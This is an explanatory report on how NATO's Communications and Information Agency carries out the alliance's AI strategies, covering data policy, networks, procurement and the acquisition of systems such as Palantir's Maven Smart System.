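# The NATO Communications and Information Agency and the Implementation of NATO's 2021 AI Strategy

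## What did the 2021 AI Strategy ask for, and where does the agency fit in?

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys, builds and runs much of the information technology that NATO's headquarters, commands and missions share. This includes office laptops, secure video calls, satellite links, missile defence software and, more recently, artificial intelligence. On 21 October 2021, the alliance's defence ministers agreed its first AI strategy and its first policy on exploiting data (NATO, 2021). NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. Such documents set aims and principles. Carrying them out involves writing requirements, finding money, signing contracts and keeping software running, and NCIA does much of that work for the systems that NATO bodies share.

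### The agency and its customers

In 2010, NATO leaders decided to streamline the alliance's 14 agencies, and the reform created NCIA on 1 July 2012 by merging five communications and computing bodies, according to NATO's page on the agency. NCIA is based in Brussels, with other sites in The Hague, Mons and Oeiras. It is the executive arm of a larger organisation to which every member country belongs. An Agency Supervisory Board, with one representative per country, oversees its work and reports to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's principal political decision-making body. The board appoints the General Manager after consulting the Secretary General. Its decisions on policy, finance, organisation and staffing must be unanimous, so a single government can hold up a change to the agency's finances or size.

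Ludwig Decamps became General Manager in July 2021, a few months before the ministers agreed the AI strategy, and Dylan Browne succeeded him in December 2025. In the agency's *Annual Report 2021*, the board's chair explained that the countries hold the decision-making authority, while NATO's Chief Information Officer and the agency's main customers attend as advisers.

Those customers include NATO's two strategic commands. Allied Command Operations (ACO), headquartered at SHAPE near Mons, plans and runs military operations. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), in Norfolk, Virginia, works on the capabilities NATO will need later. NATO headquarters and the member countries also buy from the agency. According to NCIA's *Annual Report 2025*, the agency managed 156 service agreements that year, worth 440.9 million EUR. Of these, 14 were with NATO headquarters and the command structure, and 142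 were with smaller entities.

NCIA works on a no-profit, no-loss basis, under which whoever benefits from a service or project pays what it costs. In 2025, total costs were 1,261.4 million EUR and revenue was 1,255.5 million. The deficit of 5.9 million EUR was well below the planned 24.5 million. For rough comparison, expenses in 2021 were 791.0 million EUR. The largest cost in 2025 was acquisition, at 538.2 million EUR. This covers goods and services that NCIA buys from industry to create new systems. Most of that buying falls under the NATO Security Investment Programme, one of the budgets that member countries fund jointly (NATO calls this common funding). Another 525.7 million EUR went on operating costs, and 197.5 million on outside suppliers for services already in use.

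Under this funding arrangement, ministers' wish to speed up AI becomes work for NCIA mostly when a command, a headquarters department or a group of countries funds it. The agency has some room for its own initiative, because in 2021 the board set up a mechanism to fund internal investments from the rates customers pay. But in the same year NCIA reported that demand for its services already exceeded its capacity, so AI projects had to compete with everything else its customers wanted.

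### Four aims and six principles

The full text of the 2021 AI Strategy is not public. In its summary, NATO gives the strategy four aims:

1. to lead by example in developing and using AI responsibly for defence and security;
2. to accelerate the adoption of AI in "capability development and delivery", and to help members' systems work together;
3. to protect and monitor the alliance's AI technologies and its ability to innovate;
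4. to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and others.

The ministers had in mind AI at the "enterprise, mission support and operational levels". These terms come from the RAND think tank, and the deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit had explained them in an article that NATO (2020) published a year earlier. Enterprise AI includes systems such as finance and personnel, where a failure does little immediate harm. Operational AI is used in missions, for example to control an unmanned vehicle, and a failure can be critical. Mission support, which includes logistics, maintenance and intelligence, falls between the two. The article suggested that these differences in risk could guide both the order of adoption and the rules for responsible use.

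In the end the ministers adopted one set of rules for every type of application. NATO and its members commit themselves to six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply over the whole life of a system:

- Lawfulness: AI stays within national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use judgment and care, and a human being remains clearly answerable.
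- Explainability and traceability: users and reviewers can understand an application well enough to check it.
- Reliability: each application has a well-defined use, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness within that use.
- Governability: operators can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data sets.

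Some of the six Principles are close to engineering requirements. Governability, as the 2020 article had already pointed out, means that if operators must be able to deactivate a system, somebody has to design and test that ability. Reliability and governability are probably the most demanding Principles for an agency that specifies and accepts software. The strategy also commits NATO to risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI, though the public summary does not specify which body carries them out. According to NATO, a review board dating from 2022 expects project owners to assess themselves against the Principles periodically.

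Of the four aims, the one on adoption is closest to NCIA's daily work. NATO uses "capability" to cover doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and interoperability, so new software is only one part of a capability. NCIA has a part in both developing capabilities, which means working out what is needed and how to provide it, and delivering them, which means giving users something that works. NATO lists acquisition, experimentation, systems design, testing and technical support among the agency's tasks, and NCIA's 2021 annual report has a long chapter headed "Capability Delivery". The other three aims call mainly for norms, security policy and the study of threats, although protecting AI from interference also concerns the NATO Cyber Security Centre, the part of NCIA that defends the alliance's networks.

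The public summaries of the 2021 strategy and its 2024 revision mention neither NCIA nor ACT. The 2021 summary does mention AI test centres and the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which did not yet exist and was meant to work with start-ups. The natural place to look for specific tasks would be the six outcomes that ministers agreed in 2021, but the 2021 summary omits them and the 2024 summary confirms only that there were six. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) made a similar complaint about the revision, saying that NATO had not released the full document and that the official summary contained few details. An outside reader therefore has to piece together what the ministers wanted from NCIA using other documents.

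### Who does what

NATO headquarters is responsible for AI policy. Its Innovation Unit was presenting the work on that policy publicly by November 2020. In May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), by an adviser in the headquarters' Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber Division, set out the AI strategy, the data policy and the plan to revise the strategy that summer. The lead committee for AI is now the Digital Policy Committee, on which the member countries sit, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated in November 2026.

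That committee is also responsible for the Alliance Digital Strategy, which NATO (2026) issued in January 2026. The strategy comes about as close as any public text to giving NCIA an instruction on AI. NATO bodies are to promote and accelerate the wide use of AI in digital services, "with consideration for" the Principles of Responsible Use, and their heads are to coordinate their contributions under the Secretary General's oversight. This language is firmer than anything in the 2021 summary, but it applies equally to every NATO body and came more than four years later.

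Allied Command Transformation (ACT) works on requirements and experiments. In 2021, for instance, NCIA prepared a proposal for a new operational network, estimated at 224 million EUR, in line with a programming strategy that ACT had developed. ACT's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI prototypes, trials in wargames and work to turn operational needs into use cases. ACT also contributes to policy. General André Lanata, then ACT's commander, referred to its "own contribution to the establishment of a NATO AI strategy" in his foreword to *NATO-Mation*, a study by Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2020) for the NATO Defense College.

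The same foreword is the best early evidence of how ACT and NCIA meant to work together. In it, Lanata wrote that the two had formed a partnership in the summer of 2020 to bring DevSecOps into NATO "at scale". DevSecOps combines software development, security and operations in one continuous process, so that developers can release and correct software in small steps. ACT had tried the method in a small innovation lab and wanted the rest of NATO to adopt it. The method is indirectly relevant to AI. The Innovation Unit's article argued that AI projects should start from a flexible statement of the problem and proceed by repeated trials, which is hard to do under a procurement system that fixes detailed requirements at the outset. Allied Command Transformation's *Resilience, Agility and Teleworking* (2021) reports that Lanata discussed agility in capability development with Kevin Scheid, Decamps's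 predecessor at NCIA, at a meeting in April 2021.

It is harder to tell how much came of the partnership. NCIA now runs the NATO Software Factory, a cloud environment for building and releasing software, which received its first security accreditation in 2022. By March 2026 more than 200 application teams and 3,500 users were using it, according to NCIA's *NATO Software Factory revalidated as trusted platform for secure digital delivery* (2026). This is the kind of thing Lanata was asking for, but NCIA credits its own Chief Technology Office with developing it, so it would be a stretch to call it a product of the 2020 agreement.

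NCIA's 2021 annual report gives firmer evidence of the agency's relationship with ACT. It describes a portfolio of innovation work under the Chief Technology Officer, including an annual programme for ACT and others for headquarters staff and emerging technologies. NCIA staff worked on ACT innovation projects in areas such as augmented reality and networks of connected devices. The agency's intelligence and surveillance specialists used the ACT programme to reduce the risk in future capabilities before NATO built them. Demand from ACT and from customers outside NATO's common funding was much higher that year than NCIA had planned for.

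ACT pays NCIA for technical work on experiments and for ordinary IT services, including the equipment that let ACT staff work from home during the pandemic. The two organizations' roles overlap, although ACT is usually described as developing technology and NCIA as delivering it. NCIA's engineers do some of the experimenting, and ACT has created tools that went well beyond the experimental stage. ACT expects one of these, AI FELIX, to support over 20,000 users across NATO by labeling incoming documents and routing them to the right staff.

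ACO is the main military user. According to William & Mary's *NATO ACT*, it is responsible for planning and executing all NATO operations. Its staff use what NCIA delivers and have a say in accepting it. When NCIA acquired the Maven Smart System, an AI-supported command system from the American company Palantir, operators at SHAPE took part in the user acceptance tests of July 2025. NATO headquarters owns the policy but can also be a user. In 2021, NCIA gave it technical and architectural support for a new AI project.

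NCIA is hard to find in policy documents, perhaps because its role is in delivery. NATO's innovation page lists DIANA, ACT, the Science and Technology Organization and the NATO Innovation Fund as bodies that work actively with innovators. It does not list NCIA, although NCIA often has to make new products run on NATO's networks.

### What the 2024 revision changed for a delivery body

The Revised AI Strategy responded mainly to generative AI, which NATO wanted to use, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It kept the four aims with small changes of wording, one of which matters for NCIA. In 2021 the ministers wanted faster adoption through "proposals for AI Use Cases, new structures, and new programmes". NATO's summary of the 2024 text refers to "the delivery of AI Use Cases" rather than proposals for them, and does not mention new structures or programmes.

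The revision also replaced the six unpublished outcomes with nine public ones. The outcome closest to NCIA's work is a growing range of use cases and specific requirements for NATO's own bodies, with a faster transition into capability development. A use case is a defined task for which someone wants AI, such as sorting documents or finding objects in images. To meet this outcome, a prototype has to go beyond a successful demonstration and become a requirement that NATO can fund, buy and maintain, at which point it falls within the agency's work.

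Another outcome calls for "measurable steps" to integrate AI. These steps concern the capabilities of member countries rather than NCIA's performance. Members are to make commitments through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the alliance agrees what forces and equipment each member should provide. NCIA plays a supporting part, and its analysts helped develop the targets that NATO issued to members in 2021. The public list of outcomes contains no figure or deadline for the agency's own AI work. The Alliance Digital Strategy of 2026 goes a little further by naming gains in operational effectiveness from AI as an indicator of progress, but it doesn't set a level to reach.

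The revised strategy calls for the main elements of an alliance-wide system to test, evaluate, verify and validate AI, using the test centres affiliated with DIANA. By March 2024 that network had 182 centres in 28 countries. NCIA already had a unit for independent verification and validation, which supports ACO when it decides whether to accept a system for operations. The public summary does not explain how this unit would work with the DIANA centres. A centre could tell NCIA whether a product behaves as its maker promises, but somebody would still have to test it on NATO's networks, with NATO's data and users.

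Data may be the hardest of the new demands. NATO calls the availability and management of "AI-ready, quality data" a prerequisite for secure and reliable AI systems. Two months before the revision, Nguyen had put the scarcity and poor quality of data first among the main challenges. A use case with a sponsor, a budget and a willing supplier can still fail because the records it needs are stored on separate networks under different labels, and NCIA runs many of those networks.

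## What has been done to make NATO's data, networks and staff ready for AI?

Much of NATO's preparation for AI since 2021 has concerned policies, labels, networks and training rather than models, because an AI model can use only records that it can reach over a network and that its user has the right to see. NATO's records are spread across the systems of 32 countries and many NATO bodies, in different formats and at different levels of classification. The country or body that creates a record usually decides who else may read it.

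### One query and three sources

In a hypothetical case, a planner at SHAPE asks an AI assistant whether a convoy of heavy tanks can follow a route that crosses 40 bridges. The convoy's weights and dates are in a plan on a NATO Secret network. Country A holds the engineering records of 25 bridges and country B holds those of the other 15, each in a national system with a lower classification.

The assistant first has to find the records. Country A has listed all 25 of its bridges in a catalogue that NATO staff can search, but country B has listed only nine. The assistant then needs permission to use the records, and country B reserves three of its nine for its own officers. The assistant can therefore use 31 of the 40 records.

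The national records also have to be brought together. The plan is not allowed to leave the Secret network, so copies of the records have to move to that network through a controlled gateway. The answer will then be Secret too, and country A's road engineers may be unable to read it on their everyday computers. Finally, the records have to be comparable. If country A gives a weight limit per axle and country B gives one for the whole vehicle, the assistant will compare different quantities unless someone has described the data properly.

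If the model gets all this right and reports that every bridge it found can carry the tanks, the planner may well conclude that the tanks can use the route, although nine bridges are missing from its answer. A more capable model wouldn't fix this. It could warn the planner about the six unlisted bridges only if another source showed that they were on the route.

### The data policies, 2021 to 2026

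When ministers agreed the 2021 AI Strategy, they also agreed the Data Exploitation Framework, NATO's policy on managing, sharing and using data. ACT's Data Exploitation Programme followed, so early work on data, like that on AI prototypes, was based at ACT in Norfolk rather than at NCIA.

The most detailed public text is the Data Strategy for the Alliance, which the North Atlantic Council approved in February 2025. In it, NATO aims for member countries and NATO bodies to be able to use each other's "curated, quality data" by 2030 through an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, a framework for controlled access to data and AI models across the alliance, industry and academia. Countries keep control of what they contribute.

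Several parts of the strategy address the planner's difficulties. To make data easier to find, each community keeps a catalogue of its data, and a "catalogue of catalogues" lets people and software search them all. The entries follow a NATO standard for metadata, the labels that describe a record. To control access, the strategy provides for protecting data at its source under rules that the originator sets. NATO also has an ontology for defence and security, a formal description of what terms mean and how they relate. Under this design, country B could leave its bridge records where they are and publish an entry listing what it holds and the conditions for sharing it.

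Country B still decides whether to do so. NATO only encourages members to set up boards to govern their data. The Digital Policy Committee directs the work for the alliance as a whole, and a council of national chief data officers oversees how members apply the policies. Within NATO's own bodies, the Office of the Chief Information Officer is responsible for carrying out the strategy. The text does not name NCIA, but the ecosystem it describes depends on a "Digital Backbone" of shared digital services. NCIA runs many of NATO's existing services of this kind, so its role is probably large.

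NATO published the strategy some months after approving it. A month later, Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) called data the bedrock of NATO's collective security. It urged European governments to lead, which seems right given how much the design leaves to the owners of the data.

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 is stricter. NATO requires consistent labels, metadata and access controls, with access tied to a verified identity. NATO bodies must strive to meet the strategy's objectives and apply its principles. The strategy is advisory for member countries, but it becomes mandatory for any country that joins a federated network (one that links national systems with NATO's) for NATO-led operations or for high-level political and military consultation. This obligation probably covers what a country brings to such a network,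 not everything in its national archives.

NCIA is not named here either, but federated networks are part of its regular work. According to NCIA, in 2025 it led the design of shared services for the mission network that supports NATO's vigilance activities, and checked that they met operational requirements. It also supported Steadfast Cobalt, NATO's largest exercise for testing whether members' communications and information systems work together.

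### Clouds and secret networks

Changes to office computing have reached the most people. More than 11,000 users from NATO and member countries now work in the NATO Public Cloud, which runs on commercial services. In its account of 2025, NCIA reported that it had moved 17 of 20 applications there and retired 93% of the old workstations and 87% of the local infrastructure. The remaining applications and the last two data centres were to follow by April 2026.

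This cloud is a step towards the Protected Business Network, which will handle information up to NATO Restricted, the lowest of NATO's classification levels, and give NATO bodies a single directory and standard collaboration tools. NCIA planned to choose a company to manage its cloud services in May 2026, to start moving users in June, and to reach full capability in 2029. An AI tool for summarising reports or finding documents could run on such a network, but the planner's query could not, because the convoy plan is Secret.

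NCIA has two projects at the NATO Secret level, one building on the other. The first merges several NATO Secret networks into a single environment for 32 locations, where organisations share infrastructure but keep their information separate. NCIA completed the main integration contract in June 2025 and expects final acceptance at the end of 2027. Merging the networks should remove some barriers to sharing data within NATO, but it does not by itself open any national system.

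The second project, the Operational Network Extension (ON-X), would add several clouds at the NATO Secret level. NCIA describes the design as "optimized for AI and multi-domain operations". The agency submitted the programme plan in September 2025 and is aiming for Final Operational Capability in 2030, nine years after ministers agreed the first AI strategy.

Some AI systems have not had to wait for ON-X. The Maven Smart System reached Interim Operational Capability in December 2025. NCIA also delivered equipment for a NATO-Ukraine Secret cloud with AI tools at the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, where NATO and Ukraine work together. NATO can therefore use AI on secret data before it has a common platform, but working system by system may require engineers to build and secure connections to the same data more than once.

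It is hard to tell from NCIA's annual report how much of the 2026 schedule the agency has kept. The report is dated July 2026 but describes the steps planned for April, May and June as still to come. NCIA's March 2026 announcement that the NATO Software Factory had passed its security review again is better evidence of recent progress. A shared platform can save software teams from building and securing their own environments from scratch. It helps them deliver AI software, as it does any other software, but it doesn't give a model access to another country's records.

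Admiral Pierre Vandier, the commander of ACT, presented a separate plan for a "combat cloud" to the 32 member countries on 25 November 2026, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026). He drew on experience from Ukraine, intends to involve industry heavily, and wants the cloud in operation in 2027. If he meets that date, it will be running about three years before ON-X is complete. Somebody will then have to make the two work together, and NCIA is the obvious candidate.

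### Do security rules still stop NATO from sharing data?

In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, complained that better networks are of limited use if the rules forbid people to send data over them. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports his view that the 32 members share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. Lynch asked for the "unglamorous work" of writing new data-use policies, classification guides, contract frameworks and rules on what members may release to each other.

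Lynch's complaint was about commercial intelligence, such as data that companies sell to governments. This ought to be easier to share, since a satellite company's pictures do not normally expose a country's secret sources. If even commercial data needs workarounds, records from national intelligence services are presumably harder to share. Lynch spoke more than a year after NATO approved the Data Strategy, which suggests that the new principles had not yet changed daily practice much.

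NCIA's work on satellite data fits his account. In 2025 the application for Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space, a programme that pools national and commercial satellite data, reached Initial Operational Capability. The pool grew to 18 participating countries and commercial partners, and NCIA sped up work on a single interface through which ACO can order commercial surveillance data and use it on NATO's operational network. The agency can build the connection, but it cannot decide on its own which members may see a given product or whether a company's licence allows a model to process it.

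Members have reason to be cautious about sharing data. A country that shares a record risks another member leaking it, and AI adds the risk that a model will combine individually harmless records into something sensitive. Euronews (2025) quoted a speaker who called classified data "very, very, very tricky" and said that nobody could share sovereign data at will. In the same report, Vandier asked for common rules and for members to be able to "work together with confidence in the data they use". Lynch also wanted different rules rather than fewer. He argued that, with AI, members must agree on whose model to use, its training data, its documented assumptions and the threshold of confidence. He wanted one common model and interface for national and commercial partners.

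NATO's main answer is to protect the data as well as the network. Traditionally, a user with access to a secret network can reach much of what is on it. With reliable labels, software can check each request against the user's identity and the originator's rules. In the planner's case, country B could then let SHAPE's movement planners see the three records it reserves for its own officers, without opening them to everyone at NATO. The six unlisted bridges would stay hidden until country B put them in the catalogue. In the Alliance Digital Strategy, NATO also calls for changes to security accreditation, the process of approving a system before it may handle classified information. The changes are meant to move new tools faster from trial to use, but the strategy sets no date for them.

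*NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation leader says* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Major General Dominique Luzeaux, of NATO's transformation staff, thinks the alliance has already changed course on standards, experimentation and doctrine. His view is compatible with what Lynch said, because a common data format makes sharing possible without giving anyone permission to share. Many members also have to make NATO's arrangements work with those of the European Union. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* compares the two organisations' data architectures and identifies unmanaged divergence between them as the greatest risk. NCIA has little influence over whether they diverge.

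### People and places to experiment

NCIA has an in-house data science and AI team with a laboratory in The Hague, and it held AI masterclasses in January 2025. Later that year it set up a Data and AI Centre of Excellence, which it describes as the hub for data-driven innovation across NATO. The agency's annual report does not give the centre's budget or staff numbers. In December NCIA opened the NATO Digital Foundry in The Hague, where NATO bodies, member countries, companies and non-profit organisations can develop and test new technology.

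NCIA's hub is separate from the centre that France wants to open in Rennes in 2027. La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) describes the Rennes centre as a NATO centre of excellence for defence AI, with support from Britain, Germany and Italy and some early resistance from the United States.

The NCI Academy, the agency's school for users and operators of NATO systems, taught 7,819 students in 2025, 15% more than in 2024. Nearly half of its courses covered command and control and the software for particular military functions. In addition, 2,221 NCIA staff attended internal training, and the agency recruited a record 273 civilians from outside NATO. These figures are evidence of a growing training system, but they do not include how many people learned to build, test or use AI.

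The missing number matters. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. A planner who mistakes 31 bridges for 40 makes this kind of error. The Alliance Digital Strategy requires training in how to work with AI systems, and NATO counts workforce certification rates among its measures of progress. If NATO published those rates by subject, the public could see whether users are learning to question an AI system's answers as well as ask for them.

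### The review board and "compliance"

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member country nominates one expert, is responsible for putting the six Principles of Responsible Use into practice. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) assigns it two main products, toolkits for responsible AI and a certification standard. Once the board had issued the standard, NATO bodies would have to comply with it, while member countries could choose whether to use it.

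The board relies on project owners' self-assessments. Despite the board's name, its founding summary does not describe a body that inspects systems and approves or rejects them. The certification standard was to be a "process standard", covering how a team develops and manages AI rather than how well a particular product performs. A team could follow every step and still deliver a model that fails on unfamiliar data, so the testing system planned in the Revised AI Strategy matters as well. NATO also told the board not to slow the adoption of AI unnecessarily. That is understandable in an alliance worried about falling behind, but it means that much depends on the honesty and skill of project owners.

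NCIA describes its own part in a single clause, saying that in 2025 it "advanced compliance" with the Principles. It does not explain the phrase, which could mean that project teams completed their self-assessments, that engineers added controls such as logs and off switches, or that managers wrote new internal procedures. "Advanced" suggests that the work was unfinished. In the same passage of its annual report, NCIA mentions new AI functions in planning and missile defence software, but doesn't say whether anyone assessed those functions, against which criteria or with what result.

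The board's founding summary does not name any assessed system either. A useful public assessment of the planning assistant would state which tasks NCIA had approved it for, what data the testers used, how often the assistant was wrong, and who could switch it off. NCIA could publish most of this without revealing any military plan.

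## How does the agency acquire AI systems, and which are in use?

The best-documented AI system that NCIA has delivered is the Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), which it bought from Palantir for ACO in March 2025. The purchase took six months, and the agency counts it among the fastest in NATO's history. Most shared systems involve more parties and take longer to acquire.

### From a military need to a working system

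Two official texts, NATO's *Resource Policy and Planning Board* (2025) and the procurement policy that NATO (2025) adopted in July of that year, set out most of the usual route:

1. Requirement: ACO or ACT, as the military user, describes what it needs to be able to do. It is not supposed to write the requirement around a particular product.
2. Capability plan: a Capability Programme Plan sets out what NATO will acquire, what resources this takes and when it should arrive. The Resource Policy and Planning Board, on which every member country sits, reviews the plan and decides whether to endorse it for common funding. The North Atlantic Council then approves it.
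3. Funding: each year the board recommends a five-year plan for common funding, with a ceiling for the year ahead, and the Council approves that too. Within these limits the Investment Committee carries out the NATO Security Investment Programme.
4. Buying method: the board approves an acquisition strategy. The Investment Committee or the Budget Committee then decides how NATO may buy, including whether it may do without a competition.
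5. Contract: NCIA, where it is the procurement authority, runs the competition or negotiates with the chosen supplier, and signs.
6. Acceptance: NCIA checks the product against the contract, and the military user helps it judge the result.
7. Operational capability: NATO declares the system usable in part (interim or initial capability) or in full.

Member countries have several chances to stop or delay a large purchase before NCIA can sign a contract. In its 2023 report on common funding, NATO admitted that it still needed to improve the delivery of shared capabilities, particularly in schedule and scope. It listed a review of the procurement rules among the remedies.

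### What changed in July 2025

The Council approved the resulting policy on 22 July 2025, and it took effect the same day. Eunews reported that purchases under 1.6 million EUR no longer need central authorisation and that NATO would settle disputes with bidders faster. According to NCIA's supplier guidance, *NATO Procurement Policy*, the permitted methods for larger purchases depend on the price and on whether the product is a standard commercial one.

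| Estimated value (EUR) | Most purchases | Standard commercial products and services |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 million | NCIA chooses the method | NCIA chooses the method |
| 1.6 to 3.2 million | Open competition | Open competition, competition among selected suppliers, or an order under an existing framework agreement |
| 3.2 to 9.6 million | Open competition | Open competition, or an order under an existing framework agreement |
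| Over 9.6 million | Open competition | Open competition |

NCIA needs a committee's approval to spend more than 1.6 million EUR on a purchase from a single supplier without competition (a "sole source" purchase). Acceptable reasons include urgency, compatibility with NATO's existing systems, savings of time or money, and a lack of other capable suppliers.

For AI, the more important change is probably that the policy encourages agile procurement, in which NCIA can start from a problem and let suppliers complete the design over several rounds of discussion. NATO's Innovation Unit had recommended a similar approach for AI in 2020.

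In July 2026, after a competition, NCIA awarded contracts for a new air command data platform to three companies, Anduril, Palantir and Athea. According to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026), each company will install its product in NATO's own environments, where NATO will test it in realistic missions. The companies will then make final offers, and NATO will choose one. This lets NATO see the rival products in use before it commits to one, but it has to set up and judge three trials.

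### Maven, from purchase to full capability

Maven combines data from separate command systems and lets staff apply AI models to it. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists intelligence, targeting, planning and battlefield awareness among its uses. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for the Army's own version, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* noted at the time that NATO did not disclose what it paid.

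NCIA and Palantir completed the Maven deal without competition on 25 March 2025, four months before the new procurement policy. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that, according to a SHAPE representative, the allies had agreed to a sole-source purchase and nine NATO countries were already using Maven. NCIA gave no reason in its announcement for going straight to Palantir, though compatibility and speed are both plausible. The method was unusual for the agency, which reports that it put nearly all its requirements out to competition in 2025.

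ACO expected to start using Maven within 30 days of the announcement in April. According to NCIA, staff had it working during exercise Steadfast Deterrence within three weeks. The system passed User Acceptance Testing with SHAPE's operators only in July, so some of them had probably used it before formally accepting it. That is a sensible way to try commercial software, as long as nobody relies on it for real decisions in the meantime. Maven reached Interim Operational Capability in December 2025, and NCIA planned Full Operational Capability for May 2026, with over 1,000 users across ACO.

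The declaration came a few weeks late and was worded slightly differently. Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a SHAPE story republished by the Joint Warfare Centre. Four days later, NCIA's acting chief operating officer wrote to SHAPE that the system met all of ACO's requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it to run on the classified network.

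Press reports, including Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, dropped the word "technical". The omission may matter because Maven could meet its requirements before every headquarters was using it. SHAPE said the milestone prepared the way for further installation across ACO's subordinate headquarters. In March, Janes had reported that Maven was running at SHAPE and at the command in Brunssum, with Norfolk to follow in April or May.

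Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs Task Force Maven at SHAPE, later put the number of users at more than 10,000 in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. This is ten times the planned figure, but it could include account holders who rarely use the system. According to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, everyone in ACO had access by late November 2026, but David was still complaining about colleagues of his own rank who preferred to keep using PowerPoint.

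Maven also keeps changing after acceptance. Staff had built about 50 applications on it by mid-2026, and David expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. NATO can't learn much about an application written in 2026 from the acceptance tests of July 2025. Each new application that affects targeting or planning needs its own testing, and David's team at SHAPE had only eight people, though he planned to double it.

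### Six months or 18?

NCIA has published two figures for how long the project took. The first, announced in April 2025, is six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, or roughly late September 2024 to late March 2025. This period covers the decision, the negotiation and the contract, and ends before the acceptance tests. The second, in the agency's annual report, is 18 months from the approval of funding to "operational status", so it includes delivery and testing.

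The agency doesn't define "operational status". If the term means the interim capability of December 2025, NATO approved the money in about June 2024, some three months before anyone outlined the requirement. That order would be odd, though possible if the funds came from an existing budget. If it means the full capability planned for May 2026, NATO approved the money in about November 2024, between the requirement and the contract, as one would expect. Full capability therefore seems the likelier meaning, although the same report describes it as still to come.

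The whole process took about 21 months, from the first outline of the requirement to the declaration of June 2026.

Project DEMETER, which supplies NATO's land headquarters with command software from Systematic, is a useful comparison for Maven. ACT led the design and validation and NCIA handled delivery, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability for land command and control*. The contract dates from 2024, the software reached initial capability in June 2025, and NCIA expected full capability in March 2026. Delivery after signature was therefore not obviously faster for Maven than for other commercial software. Most of Maven's time savings probably came before signature, because a sole-source buyer does not have to wait for or compare rival bids.

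### NCIA's own tools and ACT's prototypes

NCIA also adds AI to software that NATO staff already use. In 2025 it integrated its first AI functions into a Functional Area Service, NATO's term for a software system that supports one military function, such as operations planning or intelligence. These functions include an assistant for operational planners. Such an assistant can be more practical than a separate chatbot because the system already holds the plan and the planner's access rights. NCIA does not explain what the assistant does, so it could be a simple search function or a tool that drafts parts of a plan.

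The agency added AI to several ballistic missile defence tools in the same year. The risk depends heavily on which tools these are, since an error in software that tracks a real missile could lead to deaths, while one in a training simulator would only waste time. NCIA's missile defence programme improved its training tools in 2025 and tested NATO's applications together with American and Italian systems, but the agency does not link the AI functions to either activity.

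Other tools are at the laboratory stage. In July 2026, NCIA (2026) showed ACO's deputy commander a secure chatbot, an intelligence platform called Red Spider, and SANDI, a classified environment in which specialists can test and deploy AI models. On that occasion, the agency's General Manager, Dylan Browne, spoke of "experimenting" with AI applications, so it is too early to count the chatbot as a system in use.

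ACT has prototypes that resemble some of these. AIDA is an assistant for staff work, and AI CLAIRE is a semantic search tool, which looks for documents by their meaning as well as their exact words. Handing either over to NCIA would be a good test of how the two organisations divide their work. NCIA would have to find money for support, obtain security approval and maintain code that its own engineers may not have written. The agency's annual report for 2025 mentions neither tool, which is weak evidence that neither had been handed over by the end of that year. A handover may have happened later.

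Allied Command Transformation (ACT) can also get some tools into use through its own staff. Its *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026) credits a production team in its Innovation Branch with a maritime database and a system for air-to-air refuelling, both of which NATO and member countries already use in operations. If ACT can do the same with AIDA or AI CLAIRE, a formal transfer to NCIA may matter less than who pays for and fixes the software five years later.

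### OpenAI's models for cyber defence

NCIA works with OpenAI to give NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. Such models help defenders review software, investigate suspicious activity, and find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI put NATO's use at "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month" in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November 2026.

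A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The count includes both the text a model reads and the text it writes. "Up to" means that 300 billion is a peak rather than an average. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not specify the period.

A hypothetical AI agent that checks a 100,000-token program in 50 steps, rereading the whole program at each step, would consume 5 million input tokens. 300 billion tokens would be enough for 60,000 such checks in a month. A more efficient agent could do the same work with a small fraction of those tokens.

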